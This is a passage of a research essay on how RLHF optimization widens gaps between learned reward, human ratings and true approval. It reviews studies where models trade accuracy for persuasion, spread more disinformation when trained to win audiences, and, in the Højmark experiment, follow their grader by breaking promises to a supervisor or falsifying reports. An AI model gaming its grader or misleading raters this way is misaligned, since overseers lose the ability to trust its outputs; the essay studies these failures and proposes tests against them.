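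One method used a reward model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system used best-of-n sampling to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. With two open models, this raised the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points (the baseline was 7.3 in the version accepted for publication) and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With commercial models that were already extensively trained, it raised persuasion by only 0.63 points on average.

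A second method, fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points, with no significant change in persuasion. Copying successful conversations and optimizing a prediction of success can therefore have different effects on accuracy, even when both use records of what persuaded people.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims a model made, and that models that made more claims tended to get a larger share of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is about 15 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of about 5 and 1. The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive.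 When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people more.

The number of claims probably explains only part of the reward model's effect. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion across the different prompts. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect.

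The largest difference in accuracy came from training that Hackenburg and colleagues did not control. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic April update, was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not observe what OpenAI had changed, so they can't attribute the difference to user feedback.

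These results concern the gap between what persuades people and what is true, but changing someone's mind differs from earning their approval. People may be glad on reflection that an accurate argument persuaded them. The models were also explicitly told to persuade, unlike ordinary chatbots.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instructed their models to remain truthful but trained them to win over an audience. The audience was 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini, who chose between competing sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Training increased the rate of misleading or harmful content in most cases. The steepest rise was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation went from 1.7% to 4.8%. Another model's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

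El and Zou tested one model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained version 56.2% of the time. The simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time, so on average there was almost no learning gap. Misleading pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, the win rate would have risen by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of the 6-point advantage must have come from something else. The trained pitches may have been clearer or more appealing, or they may have contained exaggerations that the automated check did not count as misleading.

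### Siding with the grader

A policy can learn to make convincing errors without representing the process that rewards them. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model that gave harmful advice almost always justified it in its written reasoning as good for the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether training can also make a model do what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

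The researchers used four checkpoints, saved at different stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each test, they fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it, and follow it for their sake.

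On average over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, without mentioning the grader, the results changed much less over training. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints followed the grader more simply because they were better at absorbing documents.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leadership that wanted honesty, an early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it broke the promise 24% of the time. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second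 test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

This experiment includes no human ratings, so it doesn't separate the two gaps. It concerns the total difference between the learned estimate and what developers want. A policy that follows the grader has an incentive to exploit any grader error it has information about, whether the error came from the raters or from the model that imitates them. The same tendency to follow the grader made the late checkpoint the more honest of the two when its documents described the grader as rewarding honesty.

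Højmark and colleagues studied only one training run, mostly with short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less consistent on two of their four main coding tests. The researchers also told the models about the conflict in advance, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to discover where its grader and developers disagree.

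## What narrowing one gap does to the other

If an output scores high only because the reward model mispredicts ratings, new ratings will reveal the error. But if the output also fools the raters, new ratings will confirm its high score, as will any other test that relies on ratings. A better reward model therefore mainly removes the failures that people would have noticed and leaves the ones they approve of.

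Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) compares RLHF to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also write programs that fail silently, and customers gradually get worse software. Wentworth concludes that RLHF fixes some problems and makes the rest much harder to see. A commenter objected that RLHF might still fix enough problems for trial and error to succeed. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, so researchers add little by working on RLHF. This reply is about how researchers should spend their time and doesn't answer the objection.

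### A better reward model or better ratings

Suppose again that ratings correlate with idealized approval at 0.7 and learned estimates correlate with ratings at 0.8. Under the product rule, learned estimates correlate with idealized approval at 0.56. A perfect reward model would raise this only to 0.70, because it would reproduce the ratings' mistakes. With the reward model still at 0.8, a moderate improvement in the ratings, from 0.7 to 0.85, would raise the learned estimates' correlation with idealized approval to 0.68, almost as much as a perfect reward model would.

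The two improvements have opposite effects on the rating gap. These are the averages for the best of 1,000 outputs by learned estimate, in standard deviations:

| | Learned estimate | Human rating | Idealized approval | Learning gap | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Perfect reward model | 3.24 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Better ratings | 3.24 | 2.59 | 2.20 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

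The perfect reward model finds better outputs but widens the rating gap, because it selects more strongly for high ratings, including mistaken ones. The total shortfall is 1.43 at the starting point, of which new ratings would reveal 0.65. The perfect reward model reduces the shortfall to 0.97, but new ratings would reveal none of it.

This calculation relies on the product rule's assumptions, including that the learned estimate contains no information about idealized approval beyond what the rating contains. A reward model that averages out raters' random errors violates that assumption, and matching single ratings more closely could make it worse at predicting idealized approval.

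The calculation also assumes, perhaps optimistically, that the reward model predicts the improved ratings as well as it predicted the old ones. A rater who looks up the studies in the ibuprofen reply will give it a lower rating, but a reward model that can't look anything up may not learn to tell real studies from invented ones. If its correlation with the better ratings fell from 0.8 to 0.66, the total would return to 0.56, its value before the ratings improved.

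With heavy-tailed errors, closing one gap may not help at all. If the developer in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs eliminated the learning error, the output with the largest rating error would usually rank first instead. Its idealized approval would still be ordinary, but raters would now give it a very high score.

### Whether experiments can show where ratings are wrong

Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) led to an argument about this problem. Davis wrote both Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects them to end in disaster. In the comments, Davis continued as Simplicia and Wentworth took over as Doomimir, though Wentworth warned that he wouldn't necessarily say everything the character says.

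In the post, Simplicia asks why biased ratings should be fatal when neural networks tolerate so many wrong labels. Networks have learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every correct one. This worked only when the correct label was more common than any particular wrong one. Random mistakes meet that condition, but a shared error can make one wrong answer more common than the right one.

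In the comments, Simplicia cites Stiennon and colleagues' finding that human preference rises and then falls as optimization increases. She concedes that a second gap makes matters worse, but she is hopeful because researchers could measure the failure. She thinks people can find such problems by experiment and correct course while AI systems are still too weak to be very dangerous.

Doomimir replies that the experiment used human ratings as its final measure, so it couldn't have shown where those ratings were wrong. It would miss errors such as popular falsehoods that raters believe, citations that nobody checks, and advice whose harms take years to appear, he says. Detecting such errors requires a judgement better than the labels used in training. He cites OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalization as a good design because the researchers had better labels than the weak teacher did.

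Doomimir is right about that experiment, but his argument is a reason to design better experiments, and he says that studying the problem is tricky rather than impossible. Wen and colleagues had an answer key, so they could find errors that raters had approved. People can also notice a problem outside formal tests, as they did with OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company withdrew within days. Simplicia's hope is weakest where nobody yet has a better judgement to compare with the raters', for example when experts believe the same falsehood.

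### A test with three judgements

A developer with access to a better judgement can use it to find out which gap is growing. The developer generates outputs for a fixed set of prompts at several levels of optimization, such as the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 samples. Each output receives a learned estimate, an ordinary rating and a better-informed judgement, perhaps from an expert with plenty of time or from a hidden set of tests. Raters should not know which level an output came from. The better-informed judgement must also stay out of training, or the policy could learn to exploit it.

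| Learned estimate | Ordinary rating | Better-informed judgement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Optimization is still improving the outputs |
| Rises | Falls | Falls | The reward model makes mistakes that raters can see, so new ratings should help |
| Rises | Rises | Stays level or falls | Raters approve of the mistakes, so a better reward model won't help |
| Rises | Falls | Rises | Raters undervalue good outputs, or the informed judges and the reward model share an error |

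If the better-informed judgement rises by a smaller fraction at each level, further optimization may soon make the outputs worse, even if all three measures have risen so far.

Liang and colleagues found the pattern in the third row when they trained a shopping assistant on immediate feedback. Simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose steadily during training, while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern with human raters, but they compared outputs only before and after training, so their results don't show when approval and correctness began to diverge.

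The test needs a fairly large sample. If ordinary raters and informed judges give yes-or-no verdicts and disagree on 30% of outputs, 1,000 outputs at each level are enough to measure a change in the rating gap to within about 5 percentage points. The informed judges may also share the raters' blind spots. Developers can check for this by planting known errors, such as invented studies, and counting how many the judges catch.

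### Critiques and debate

Ratings can improve when a model points out flaws that the rater might miss. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using a weaker model as the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution, and a critic then agreed or disagreed. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the judge's approval of wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and had little effect on how often the judge rejected correct ones. A single critique worked about as well as a debate with rebuttals.

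In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that before relying on critiques, a developer should test how accurate the critic is and whether the judge checks its objections.

Debate can also make human judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Their improvement on related topics was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

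A critique is a persuasive text, so it can mislead the rater it is meant to help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people different kinds of AI help with fact-checking. When the help included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. They did better with only search results and quoted evidence. But as they gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

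The rater's attitude toward AI also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data tables that an AI had filled in. Those who liked AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate overall, but they also changed more entries that were already right.

Training could make this worse. If developers reward a critic for changing the rater's mind, the critic may learn to raise objections that sound convincing whether or not they are true. Elasky and colleagues didn't test this, because they used critiques to label solutions but didn't train models on those labels.

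Debate also does little to help a judge who can't check either side's claims. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the process is a ceremony for seeing distant places. He knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, and testing the powder would be dangerous. More capable models may put human raters in this position more often. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier research which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticize, so it is unclear whether the rater ends up better or worse off.

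### Feedback after the outcome

Another approach is to ask for the rating after the consequences are known, so raters don't have to predict them. Real consequences can be slow, expensive or harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them when training their second shopping assistant. A false promise could still influence the simulated purchase, but not whether the product had the required feature.

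This training reduced regret among real people. Of the participants who bought something, 64% regretted it after using the assistant trained on immediate feedback, compared with 23% for the one trained on simulated outcomes. Participants' immediate ratings of the second assistant also correlated with how good their purchases were, while their ratings of the first showed no significant correlation. Participants had the same amount of information with both assistants, but their immediate ratings of the second were more reliable because it misled them less.

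Delayed feedback can only correct errors that the outcome reveals. Participants who decided not to buy learned nothing further, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant had talked them out of a good product. The simulation must also include the harm. Wentworth's essay gives the example of leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that took decades to become clear. A simulator that left out the damage would give leaded gasoline a good score every time, and showing the result to more raters wouldn't help. Waiting also doesn't help if an output has changed what the person wants.

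### Sending doubtful cases to better judges

Careful judgement is expensive, so developers may want to save it for cases where ordinary ratings are likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues tried a version of this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better (71.3% against 60.5%). Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the human raters the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

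At 89.3% accuracy, about 205 errors remained, and about 125 of them were in sentences that no human rater saw because the AI was confident. This method finds cases where the AI is unsure, which are not always the cases where it is wrong.

Disagreement among raters has the same weakness. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people agree more about two answers when the answers' AI ratings are clearly different, and suggests assigning fewer human raters to those cases. This would save money, but people also agree when they all make the same mistake, so a developer who followed the advice would check some shared errors less closely.

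Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculated how much feedback such cases require. In his model, a fraction α of cases are hard. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which of two actions is better in the hard cases. A rating of a hard case favours a given action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. Ratings of other cases are coin flips that give no clue to which world is real. After n cases, for any method of learning, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

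(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

Here γ is the loss from choosing the wrong world, artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, and κ is the average evidence from one rating of a hard case. About nα of n cases are hard, so the n cases supply at most nακ of evidence. The chance of choosing the wrong world is then at least ¼e^(−nακ), by a standard result in statistics.

Suppose 1% of cases are hard and raters judge them correctly 60% of the time, so that ε is 0.1. Reducing the loss to 1% of γ then takes at least about 4,000 cases. If a reliable flag identifies the hard cases, the developer can take a majority vote on those alone, and the number of ratings needed is

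T = log(γ/η) / (2ε²),

where η is the acceptable loss. In this example T is about 230, though the developer must look through about 23,000 cases to find that many hard ones. Without the flag, a simple vote over all the ratings would need about 2.3 million of them to give the same guarantee, because the coin flips would drown out the useful ratings. Better judges reduce the number further. If they were right 80% of the time, 26 ratings would be enough.

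The bound applies only if ratings of hard cases still contain some information about which action is better. Gaikwad describes these ratings as systematically biased, and his definition, taken literally, makes raters favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. The ratings would then look identical in both worlds, so collecting more of them couldn't distinguish the two. More ratings can even make the choice worse. If raters are right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of 230 picks the worse action at least about 99% of the time. To identify the better action, the developer needs judges who don't share the raters' error.

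The flag can fail too. If 1% of cases are hard, and the flag catches half of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, fewer than one in ten flagged cases will be hard. Gaikwad suggests flagging cases where two models trained on different data disagree, but both may have learned the same bias from their raters, just as a detector used to penalize agreement can miss subtler forms of agreement. Developers therefore also need to send some randomly chosen cases to the better judges. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 10 hard cases. Sampling from the optimized policy should find more, since selecting for a high learned score makes hard cases more common whenever they score above average.
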